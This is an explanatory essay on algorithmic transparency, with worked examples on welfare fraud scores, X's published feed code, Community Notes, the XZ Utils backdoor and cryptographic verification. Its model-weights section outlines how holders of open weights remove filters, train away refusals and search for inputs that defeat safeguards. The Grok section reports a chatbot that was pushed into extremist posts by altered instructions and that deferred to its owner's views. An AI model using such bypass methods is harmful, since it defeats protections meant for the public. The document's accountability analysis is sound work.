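| Source code | Inputs, order of steps, hand-written exceptions | Security flaws and anti-abuse rules | Partly: copies remain, but it can fix the flaws | Scan and repair first, and hold back the anti-abuse code |
| Model weights | How the model responds to any case they choose | A private copy to experiment on and alter | No | Let outsiders query the model, or give vetted researchers a copy |
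| Training data | Whom the data represents and how people labelled it | Personal details | No | Publish sources, dates and summary statistics |
| Prompts and settings | What the operator told the model to do | Hints for getting round the instructions | Mostly: it can rewrite them | Publish them with a dated history, minus passwords and private details |
| Thresholds | Where the cut-off lies and whom it catches | A target to stay under | Mostly: it can move them | Publish how many people each threshold selects |
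| Logs | Error rates, and how often officials overrule the system | Personal details, and a record of what gets through | No | Publish totals by group, and show people their own records |
| Human procedure | Whether anyone really reviews the output | A little about when reviewers are rushed | Yes: it can change the procedure | Publish it |

Publishing source code helps attackers, so its effect on security depends on whether outside testers make up for that help. An organisation can also leave out the few components that work only while they are secret. The discussion site Reddit once published its code except for the "vote fuzzing" component, which protected its rankings from automated accounts. An omission like this does little harm to accountability if the organisation discloses it and explains what the missing component does.

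### A worked example of gaming

People can exploit a published scoring rule without breaking into anything. Suppose a welfare office investigates any household that scores above 60. A missed appointment adds 15 points, and a mismatch between declared income and tax records adds 30. One household has both, and its other circumstances add 25, so it scores 70. If it knows its own score, it can respond to each disclosure as follows:

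| What the office publishes | What the household can do | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | Nothing useful: it must lose at least 10 points but doesn't know how | 70 |
| The appointment rule | Attend its appointments | 55 |
| The tax rule | Declare the missing income | 40 |
| Both rules | Attend its appointments and leave the income undeclared | 55 |

If the office publishes its rule on missed appointments, a household can start attending them and go on hiding income, and the office loses a case that it should have examined. The rule that checks declared income against tax records works better in public. Employers and banks supply those records, so the household can't edit them, and the simplest way to clear a mismatch is to declare the income. The rule is hard to beat, though a determined cheat could ask for cash wages next year. If the mismatch is the tax office's mistake,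 an honest household can learn from the published rule which record to have corrected. But if the office publishes both rules, a cheat will take the easier way out and attend appointments rather than declare the income.

Gaming also changes who remains under suspicion. Suppose 100 households score 70 in this way, and 40 of them are cheating. Once the appointment rule is public, 36 of the cheats make sure to attend. Only 30 of the 60 honest households do, because the rest are ill or never saw the notice. The office now investigates only the other 34 households and catches 4 cheats, so its success rate drops from 40% to 12%.

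The office could change the score instead of hiding the appointment rule. If it cuts the penalty for a missed appointment to 5 points and lowers the threshold to 50, this household scores 60 when it misses appointments and 55 when it attends. The office investigates it either way, unless the mismatch disappears. The new score gives less weight to missed appointments, which may be a real clue while nobody is gaming them, but the office can publish it without giving cheats an easy way to avoid investigation.

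### Gaming and real improvement

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. Jury designs a rule for sorting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule, may change an input before Jury applies the rule. Contestant weighs the benefit of a better result against the cost of the change. If escaping an investigation is worth €500 to a household, it will attend an appointment to escape one when attending costs €20 in lost wages. It won't forge a tax record to do so if avoiding the risk of prosecution is worth more than €500 to it.

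Jury tries to choose a rule that stays accurate after Contestant responds. Hardt and colleagues prove that, when the difficulty of changing inputs can follow any pattern, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A designer therefore has to know something about which inputs are easy to change.

Their model treats every change as a loss for Jury, but a student who studies because there will be an exam is not cheating. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes effort that the evaluator wants from effort that only improves the measurements. In its classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

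Suppose, for example, that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one mark. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade by 3 points and studying by only 2. If the two marks count equally, studying raises the average by 2 points and cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so the student studies even though the grading rule is public. But if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, spending half an hour on each raises both marks by 2.5 points, which is more than an hour of studying adds however the marks are weighted.

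Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a public rule can encourage the intended effort only if people can't get better measurements by putting that effort into something else. They also show that if some reasonable rule works, a weighted sum works too. A list of points, like the fraud score's, is a weighted sum, so an office doesn't need a more complicated formula to encourage honesty.

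People who aren't trying to cheat can also respond to a public rule in ways that hurt them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if a child welfare tool counts using them as a sign of risk. A fixed threshold also limits how much people improve. In the model in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), people make only enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and they may misunderstand the rule or what affects their score.

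### How much gaming costs in practice

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured the downside of publishing a rule in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, and models predicted characteristics such as income from the records. Participants could earn money by getting the app to predict a particular answer. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule.

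Disclosure reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average. The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of a call was easier than how much the length varied. Disclosure reduced the performance of models that accounted for these differences by only about 8%. A welfare claimant has more at stake than these participants did, but also risks prosecution, so the percentages may not carry over to a fraud score. A welfare office can still use the method to estimate how much disclosure would reduce its model's performance before publishing anything.

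Officials can game a score too. From 1994 Colombia gave households a poverty score from 0 to 100, based on door-to-door interviews, and urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. In municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, 97% of those families scored below 47. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

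Camacho and Conover suspected that politicians were trading eligibility for votes, and the break was indeed larger where mayoral elections were closer and smaller where more people read newspapers. Keeping the formula from the public would not have prevented the manipulation, because the officials who ran the interviews already had it. But the researchers needed the formula, the threshold and the records to uncover the manipulation.

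### The legal argument over secrecy

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the fullest legal account of why a designer might hide a rule, which is that people who know it can game it. In one example, someone straps a fitness tracker to a dog and looks healthier to an insurer without being any healthier. People can also lie about an input, avoid being observed, or flood the system with misleading cases. Gaming usually makes the system less accurate, and in extreme cases the results may reflect little except who was willing to game it. Wealthier and better-educated people tend to be better at gaming, so the errors fall mainly on others.

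But Bambauer and Zarsky list countermoves to gaming other than secrecy, such as changing the model often, adding randomness, collecting more data or relying on facts that people can't easily alter. They also see some value in gaming, because it gives people some control over how others judge them. They think whether a designer should prevent it depends on which of these values matters most in the case at hand.

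Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, object that governments and companies use the threat of gaming as a blanket excuse for secrecy. Gaming does harm only if a system relies on an input that is loosely connected to the quality being judged, if people can change that input, and if the change is worth the effort. Even then, some changes make people more deserving or correct a mistake in the system. Someone trying to game a model with many inputs may also have to coordinate several changes.

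Cofone and Strandburg would nearly always publish the outcome that a model predicts, because nobody can game it. A parole tool meant to identify violent offenders may really predict rearrest for any crime. A fraud score may predict whether an investigator will record an overpayment, even one that could be an honest mistake. Citizens can object to the choice of outcome without learning how to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest publishing a list of inputs without their weights, as banks and credit bureaus do.

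That compromise fails for the missed appointment. A cheat who sees appointments on the list doesn't need to know that they are worth 15 points, because attending takes little effort and can only help. Complexity also gives less protection when the weights are public, since a computer can try thousands of changes to a file and report the easiest one that passes.

Secrecy also has weaknesses. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people learn about a rule by watching the decisions it produces, and that insiders learn it first. An office also reveals part of its rule whenever it asks claimants a question. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey.

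Cofone and Strandburg are right to demand specifics from an office that wants to keep a rule secret. The office should be able to name the input that people would game, explain how they would do it, and say why it can't use a better input. If the explanation would itself help people cheat, the office can give it to an auditor in confidence.

### Model weights

Publishing the weights of a fraud score reveals the whole rule, so the main danger is that people will game it. X might withhold the learned weights of its feed for the same reason. With a large language model, the main worry is that someone will use it to cause harm, and releasing the weights makes this harder to prevent than releasing the code does.

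Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and they usually add filters that check what users send and what the model returns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train it further until it no longer refuses. They can also more easily find inputs that get the model to answer dangerous requests, because they can measure how each change to an input affects the model's internal calculations instead of guessing from its answers. Some inputs found on one model also work on others.

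Once a language model's weights are published, nobody can recall or repair the copies people have downloaded. People who run open-source software have a reason to install security fixes, because they are usually the ones a flaw endangers. But someone who is misusing a language model will keep the old version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large expert assessment of general-purpose AI, concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when weights are open, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

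An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one can catch what another misses. A developer that releases the weights controls only the training. Safeguards on closed models are also far from perfect. According to the update, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. A company running a model on its own servers may notice the failed attempts and close the account, but it can't monitor attempts on a private copy.

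There are also strong reasons to release weights. Outside researchers can study the model itself instead of only its answers, as they did with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model that was close to the best of its time. A city that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send residents' files to a supplier. It can also keep the same version for years, so an auditor can repeat last year's tests on the same model. A supplier that hosts a closed model might replace it without warning. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI and for what.

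The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. The 2025 update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A model weaker than those already available gives attackers little new. This argument is less reassuring for the strongest models, because each developer can point to the previous release even as the danger grows with each new one.

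Most organisations that run decision-mediating systems aren't at that frontier. If a city adapts an open model to summarise residents' comments, its version is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original. The city should still test its version with the safeguards removed, because some people will run it that way, and should check whether it repeats anything residents wrote in confidence.

### Training data and logs

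Removing the names from training data doesn't make it anonymous. Suppose a city publishes 20,000 welfare files that give each person's postcode (one of 100), birth year (one of 60), month of last move and number of children (from 0 to 4). There are 100 × 60 × 12 × 5 = 360,000 combinations, or 18 for every file. If people were spread evenly across them, about 95% would have a combination that no one else in the files shared. A neighbour who knew those four facts about someone could find their file and read the rest of it. Real people cluster in some combinations, which protects a few of them, but real files also contain many more facts that could single them out.

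Publishing a model's weights may expose some of its training data, even if the data itself is kept private, because models can memorise parts of what they train on. This matters most for a model that a city has trained on case notes or private messages.

When privacy rules out publishing the data, Cofone and Strandburg suggest publishing where it came from. For a fraud score, the city could state which years the files cover, how it chose them and who decided that a case was fraud. If most of the files came from neighbourhoods that investigators already visited often, outsiders can ask whether the model has learned where fraud happens or only where investigators looked for it. They can't measure the bias without the files, so an auditor may still need confidential access to them.

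Logs raise the same privacy problem, and a chat assistant's logs may include things users have told nobody else. Yet logs are the best evidence of what a system does in real use. A welfare office can publish how many people in each group it investigated, how many of those investigations found nothing, and how often caseworkers overruled the score. It should merge very small groups, because a total of one describes a single person. The office can also show each claimant the data it used about them, since the claimant may be the only person who can spot a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg expect this to create little risk of gaming in most cases.

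### Grok's published prompts

On 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) described this as a first for a frontier AI company, but TechYes noted that Anthropic had also published its prompts. Publishing the prompts gave attackers little help, because people had already found ways to make chatbots reveal their hidden instructions.

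The published prompts soon gave outsiders a plausible explanation for offensive posts by Grok before xAI offered one. Over the 4 July weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Reporters had already noticed the new lines when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and Nazi references on 8 July, some of them unprompted.

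xAI's own explanation was different. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed a change made late on 7 July to code that runs before a request reaches the model. xAI's apology, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, said that the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. The change had also added an older set of instructions, which told Grok to be "maximally based". The Verge Today pointed out that these were separate from the lines that reporters had seen.

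If xAI's account is right, outsiders were reading one set of instructions while Grok was also following another. They couldn't test this account because they had neither the surrounding code, which would have shown how the old instructions got in, nor the weights, which would have let them compare Grok's responses with and without the suspicious lines. The prompts also didn't show how training had shaped the model's response to such instructions, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* noted that xAI still disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

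A newer version, Grok 4, had a problem that came from the model itself. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for its maker's (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company added an instruction against this to the public prompt, with a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). Readers could see from the prompt that xAI had found a fault and how it was containing it, but they couldn't examine the weights that caused it.

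An operator that publishes its prompts should publish every instruction that can reach the model, including those that other code inserts, and record when each one changed. Even if the set is complete, readers still have to take the operator's word that the system is using it.

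## Showing that the published system is the one in use

X has published more and more of the code behind its feed to earn people's trust. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code. Its releases since 2023, when it was still called Twitter, give a good idea of how much outsiders can confirm by reading published code.

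### X's feed from 2023 to 2026

For each post that X's "For You" feed might show someone, a model estimates the chance that the person will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each chance by a fixed number, adds up the results and ranks posts by the total, highest first. X's staff choose these multipliers, whereas the model's weights come from training.

Twitter published part of the code in March 2023, and a readme file gave the multipliers. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), they were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply was therefore worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives the same ratio. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) mistakenly reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget repeated the figure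 three years later.

Some people also misread the code and reported that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine. Messing found that the lines they cited belonged to Spaces, an audio product. The release contained no model weights or data, so readers could not calculate the predictions that the multipliers applied to. Twitter soon deleted code that measured how often the feed showed posts by particular groups of users, but the deleted lines remained visible because GitHub keeps earlier versions.

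Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that X never updated this code. In fact X made a large update in 2025, which added 65,319 lines and brought its language model Grok into moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer audited the result, about 615,000 lines in all. They started from the finished timeline and traced each component back to whatever supplied it. They set aside code that the current feed never calls, which contained 36 references to parameters that could otherwise have passed for missing pieces. They then sorted what was left into four classes:

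- the release contains both the logic and its values;
- the release contains the logic, but X sets the values elsewhere;
- the code calls a service or model that the release leaves out;
- only the component's name appears.

In 13 places, live code depended on something that X had not published. For the components that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the others, readers could see only a name or a call to something hidden.

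X released a new system on 20 January 2026, replacing the old one's hand-built features with a model adapted from Grok. This time X withheld the multipliers "for security reasons", presumably because people could use them to game the feed. It also left out the trained model and the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon most wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the surrounding code does.

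PPC Land (2026) reported that the advertising code Musk had promised was missing. The documentation also described the published model as representative of the internal one except for "specific scaling optimizations", so by X's own account the two were not identical. Musk defended X by saying that the public could at least watch it struggle to improve a bad algorithm, which no other social media company allowed.

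Musk had also promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Counting from 20 January, four were due by 12 May. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) is a copy of the repository that includes X's update of 15 May. It has only three commits (saved sets of changes), including the original, so X had made at most two updates by then.

The notes for the May update announced a pipeline that outsiders could run from start to finish, a small trained model in a 3 GB archive, and code for advertisements and spam detection. Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the service that assembles the feed would not compile because 16 files referred to a missing module. Grok's prompts were also absent, and the ranking model's folder held only a readme in the copy Aras examined.

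X published far more on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the release included the working multipliers, the code that trains and runs the ranking model, and synthetic data to try it on. The multiplier for a reply had fallen to 5, while the multiplier for sharing a post by copying its link was 20.

| Release | Multipliers | Trained ranking model | What outsiders could run |
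|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published | No | Nothing complete |
| 2025 update | Some defaults, which X could override | No | Nothing complete |
| January 2026 | Withheld | No | Demonstration code |
| May 2026 | Withheld | A small one, according to X | Less than X announced, according to Aras |
| August 2026 | Published | Code to train one on synthetic data | The scoring model |

Even the new figures were easy to misread. A report has a multiplier of −234 and a like has one of 0.5, so people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the multipliers apply to the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the post's score,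 and the chance of a report subtracts 234 × 0.00004, or about 0.009.

X justifies the August release by saying that people should be able to "answer for themselves" whether the platform is limiting their reach (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model before the release. X still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers can't learn to evade them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

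The researchers' test shows that the published code works, but not that X's servers use it. Musk said in July that X would invite third parties to examine the running system and confirm that it matches the published code. That would be valuable, although an inspection covers only the day it takes place.

Outsiders can test some simple rules themselves. Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* reports that X added a filter called Brazil2026ElectionFilter to the repository on 14 August. According to The Brazilian Report (2026), X switched it on two days later to keep Brazilian candidates' posts out of the feeds of people who don't follow them. Anyone can check this by comparing the feeds of two accounts, one that follows a candidate and one that doesn't. The multiplier for a reply is much harder to check this way because the viewer never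 sees the predictions it applies to.

X also lets some users download a report of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility. The report at first gave only monthly totals, and in September X added to it the restrictions that governments had required, according to Engadget's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). The report helps users who suspect a hidden penalty, but it is not independent evidence because X compiles it.

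### Community Notes

Outsiders can check another of X's systems, Community Notes, much more thoroughly. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the ratings and the code that decides which notes to show, so anyone can recompute the results.

The core of the algorithm fits a formula to all the ratings at once:

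predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline and i_u is how generous the rater is. The program infers a viewpoint for each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) from the pattern of ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who agrees with it.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous, so i_u is 0. Three raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has −1. If all four give a note the top rating of 1, the formula fits with i_n = 0.8 and f_n = 0. If the three at +1 rate it 1 and the one at −1 rates it 0, then i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. In the second case, the note has an average rating of 0.75, but if the cut-off for i_n is 0.4, X won't show it.

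In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a feature that lets X users ask for a note on a post. They downloaded about 1.8 million notes and 150 million ratings and ran the algorithm themselves. The status they calculated matched the one on X for 99.7% of the notes they replicated. This is strong evidence that the published algorithm is the one in use, and obtaining it required no special access. The mismatches in the other 0.3% could come from differences in timing or from an unpublished rule, and someone would have to examine those notes to find out.

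Open code also lets researchers look for weaknesses. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by running the algorithm on simulated ratings, in which the true helpfulness of every note was known and some raters tried to manipulate the outcome. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studied coordinated manipulation of the core formula but left out X's additional defences, such as the detection of cliques who rate the same notes. An attack that works on the formula may therefore fail on X. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted the model with two dimensions of viewpoint instead of one, to test whether one is enough to describe raters' disagreements.

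Recomputing the results doesn't prove that the ratings are complete. If X dropped some ratings before publishing the data and running the algorithm, the recomputed results would still match. Volunteers can reduce this risk by checking that their own ratings appear in the published data.

The same method can't work for a feed or a fraud score, because the inputs are people's viewing histories or welfare files. The operator has to prove, without publishing those inputs, that the published system is the one in use.

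### The XZ Utils backdoor

A program can differ from its public source code even when nobody at the organisation intends it. XZ Utils is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way in.

The public repository contained test files that looked like ordinary damaged data but concealed malicious code. The script that extracted and activated this code was only in the packaged download, from which Linux distributors build their versions. On some systems the code altered the remote login program so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the malicious code in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer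 than usual. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected releases.

The script was in the package but not in the repository, so someone could have read every line of code in the repository without finding it. Few people compared the two, because packages often contain extra files for harmless reasons.

### Fingerprints and reproducible builds

The simplest way to compare two files is to compare their cryptographic hashes. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so if the hashes match, the files are identical. Calculating a hash takes seconds, and the tools are free.

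A fingerprint is useful only if it covers everything that affects the result. In the invented fraud model with weights a and b, changing b from 0.2 to 1.0 sends more single parents to investigators while the code's fingerprint stays the same. The operator therefore also needs to fingerprint the weights, prompts, thresholds and settings. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) makes this point about commercial language models, whose names don't change when the model does. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, helped X with its August release and warns that publishing the running weights alone would not have shown which system X had released.

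Computers run compiled programs, not source code, and compiling the same source twice often gives different files. The compiler may record the time, for example, or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences:

1. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and the build instructions.
2. The developer compiles the program and publishes its fingerprint.
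3. Outsiders follow the same instructions on their own machines and compare fingerprints.

If several unconnected people rebuild the program and get the same result, it almost certainly came from that source code. Most of the work is tracking down every source of variation, which can take engineers a long time for a large old program. A rebuild doesn't show that the source is safe, or that anyone is running the program. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the infected package also wouldn't have exposed its backdoor, because everyone would have reproduced it. People would have had to build from the repository, or compare the package with the repository first.

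A trained model is harder to reproduce. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Over millions of training steps, such differences can lead to different weights. So it is usually better to treat the weights as a fixed file with its own fingerprint than to ask outsiders to recreate them. Tang also recommends running the model so that the same input always gives the same output (deterministic inference), which lets an auditor repeat a decision exactly.

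### Public logs

An operator could still show one fingerprint to an auditor and another to the public, or secretly replace an earlier one. A public log prevents this if nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The operator adds the fingerprint of each release, and the log combines its entries into a single summary fingerprint. Outside organisations, called witnesses, keep copies of the summary and compare them.

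Nobody has to download the whole log to check an entry. The log combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to the summary. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, are enough to confirm that a release is in it. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

The log proves that the operator published a particular fingerprint and didn't change it later, but not that any server is running that release. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it without detection. An operator can rewrite logs that it controls. If outsiders have witnessed a log, the operator can't tamper with existing entries, but it could have entered false information in the first place. Ruling out false entries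 requires hardware that attests to the software as it runs.

They also warn that an authentic record may cover less than it seems to. In one collection of fingerprints of public web addresses, 74 readings stopped at exactly the measuring tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Each fingerprint was correct for what the tool read, but that may have been only the beginning of the page. A log of feed releases should therefore state which components each fingerprint covers and which it leaves out.

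### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a chip in the server measures the software as it starts and signs a statement of its fingerprint, using a key that the software can't read. Apple uses this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The system has been in service since 2024, and works roughly like this:

1. Apple adds the fingerprint of each software release to a public log.
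2. A server starts up, and its security chip signs a statement of what it is running.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log.
4. If both are in order, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.

Because the phone does the checking, Apple can't quietly direct one person's request to a server with different software. Apple also gives researchers the software images and tools to examine them, but has published source code for only some components. Apple aims to prove that the servers don't keep or expose users' data. Attestation doesn't show that the answers are accurate or fair.

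The major cloud companies rent out servers and AI chips that support attestation, which usually slows a large model only slightly. Most of the work is in reorganising the system so that every update, including urgent repairs, goes through the log. Operators who change settings several times a day will find this a burden.

The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and an operator has physical access to its own servers. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, an operator could sign false statements about its software. So attestation protects well against remote intruders and dishonest employees without physical access to the machines, but less well against an operator determined to deceive. Having another company host the servers helps, provided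 the two don't collude.

### Commitments made in advance

Some operators can't publish a rule while they are using it, but can prove later that they didn't change it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed cryptographic commitments for this purpose. Suppose a welfare office wants to keep its threshold of 0.80 secret for a year. It appends a long random string to the threshold and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together. When a claimant appeals, the office shows the threshold and the string to a judge, who recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one.

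The random string is necessary because thresholds are easy to guess. There are only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, so without the string anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match.

A commitment takes almost no effort to make, but the office must not lose the string. The commitment proves that the rule existed on the date of publication and has not changed since, but not that the rule was sensible or that the office followed it. The office could also commit to ten different thresholds and later reveal whichever suits it, so the public log should allow only one commitment for each period.

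Kroll and colleagues also applied the idea to lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to allocate some visas. If a welfare office randomly chooses some claimants to investigate, it can commit to a secret starting number before the claims arrive. It combines that number with a public random number drawn afterwards, and the result determines whom it investigates. This prevents claimants from predicting the draw and the office from rigging it to pick a particular person.

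Tang suggests something similar for language models. The developer would deposit a copy of the deployed model with a third party and commit to a date or condition for releasing it, such as when equally capable models are already public. Outsiders could then check years later whether the developer had tested the same model it deployed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a fraud score, the city would first publish a commitment to the model's weights. With each score, it would produce a proof that the score follows from the claimant's data and the committed weights. The claimant's lawyer could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip or its owner.

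The drawback is the amount of computation, because the operator has to turn every step of the model's calculation into equations and prove that they all hold. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) found considerable progress with smaller models but judged the methods far too inefficient for the largest language models. Researchers have since built tools to make the methods more practical, such as the compiler in *ZKTorch* (2025), and *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the approach from single outputs to audits. In 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander still described the technique as maturing. It suits a small fraud-scoring model much better than a system that ranks a feed. If proving one prediction took 10 seconds, proving the predictions for 1,500 candidate posts would take more than four hours.

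An operator can save money by proving only a sample of its decisions. Suppose a city secretly uses a different model for 1% of claimants. If an auditor picks 300 cases at random and demands a proof for each, the chance that at least one comes from the other model is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The city must commit to all its scores before the auditor chooses. Otherwise it could correct the suspicious ones first.

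Even a valid proof covers only the calculation. The input data may be wrong, and a caseworker may have ignored the resulting score.

### One feed request, step by step

Suppose X used all these methods except zero-knowledge proofs, which would be too slow to run on every request, and a user called Ana opened her feed.

1. Before Ana's request, X publishes a release. Outsiders rebuild the code and get the same fingerprint. X logs it together with fingerprints of the model weights, multipliers and filters.
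2. A server starts the release, and its chip signs a statement with the fingerprints. Ana's app checks them against the log and then sends her request.
3. The server collects candidate posts, about 1,500 of them in the 2023 system. If another service without attestation supplies them, it could leave out a post and nothing later in the chain would reveal this.
4. The model predicts what Ana will do with each post. For one post it estimates a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 0.2% of copying the link and 0.01% of a report. With the August multipliers, these contribute 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.0234, which gives a score of 0.1166. Ana doesn't follow the author, so the server multiplies this by 0.75 and gets 0.087.
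5. A filter removes posts with certain labels. If a private Grok system assigned a label, Ana can learn that it removed the post but not whether the label was justified.
6. The server sends the ranked posts with a signed receipt, which contains the release's fingerprint, a commitment to the inputs and the final order. Her app confirms that the order on the screen is the same.
7. Months later, an auditor picks some receipts at random. X gives the auditor the inputs in confidence, and the auditor reruns the release and compares the results.

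The chain would show that X handled Ana's request according to the published release, given the candidates and labels that other services supplied. An auditor should examine those services next. The auditor would also have to check whether the predictions were any good, since the chain would also confirm a biased model's scores.

### Signs that a release is for show

Few organisations will build the whole chain, but anyone can check whether a release is a serious attempt. The quickest test is to ask a competent engineer to produce one ranked list or one score from it. X's January release would have failed this test because it had no trained model. The August release does better, since outside researchers got its scoring model to work. An organisation may have good reasons to withhold its real model and data. A smaller model with synthetic data is then a reasonable substitute, if the organisation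 explains how they differ from the real ones.

A release can be accurate when it appears and out of date a month later, so it should also include a history of its changes. The January repository had a single commit, so readers couldn't see what had changed or when. Evaluators should compare the dates of a release's updates with the dates of the organisation's announced product changes. Musk later described new models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* found that X had not published enough to show how these models would affect the ranking.

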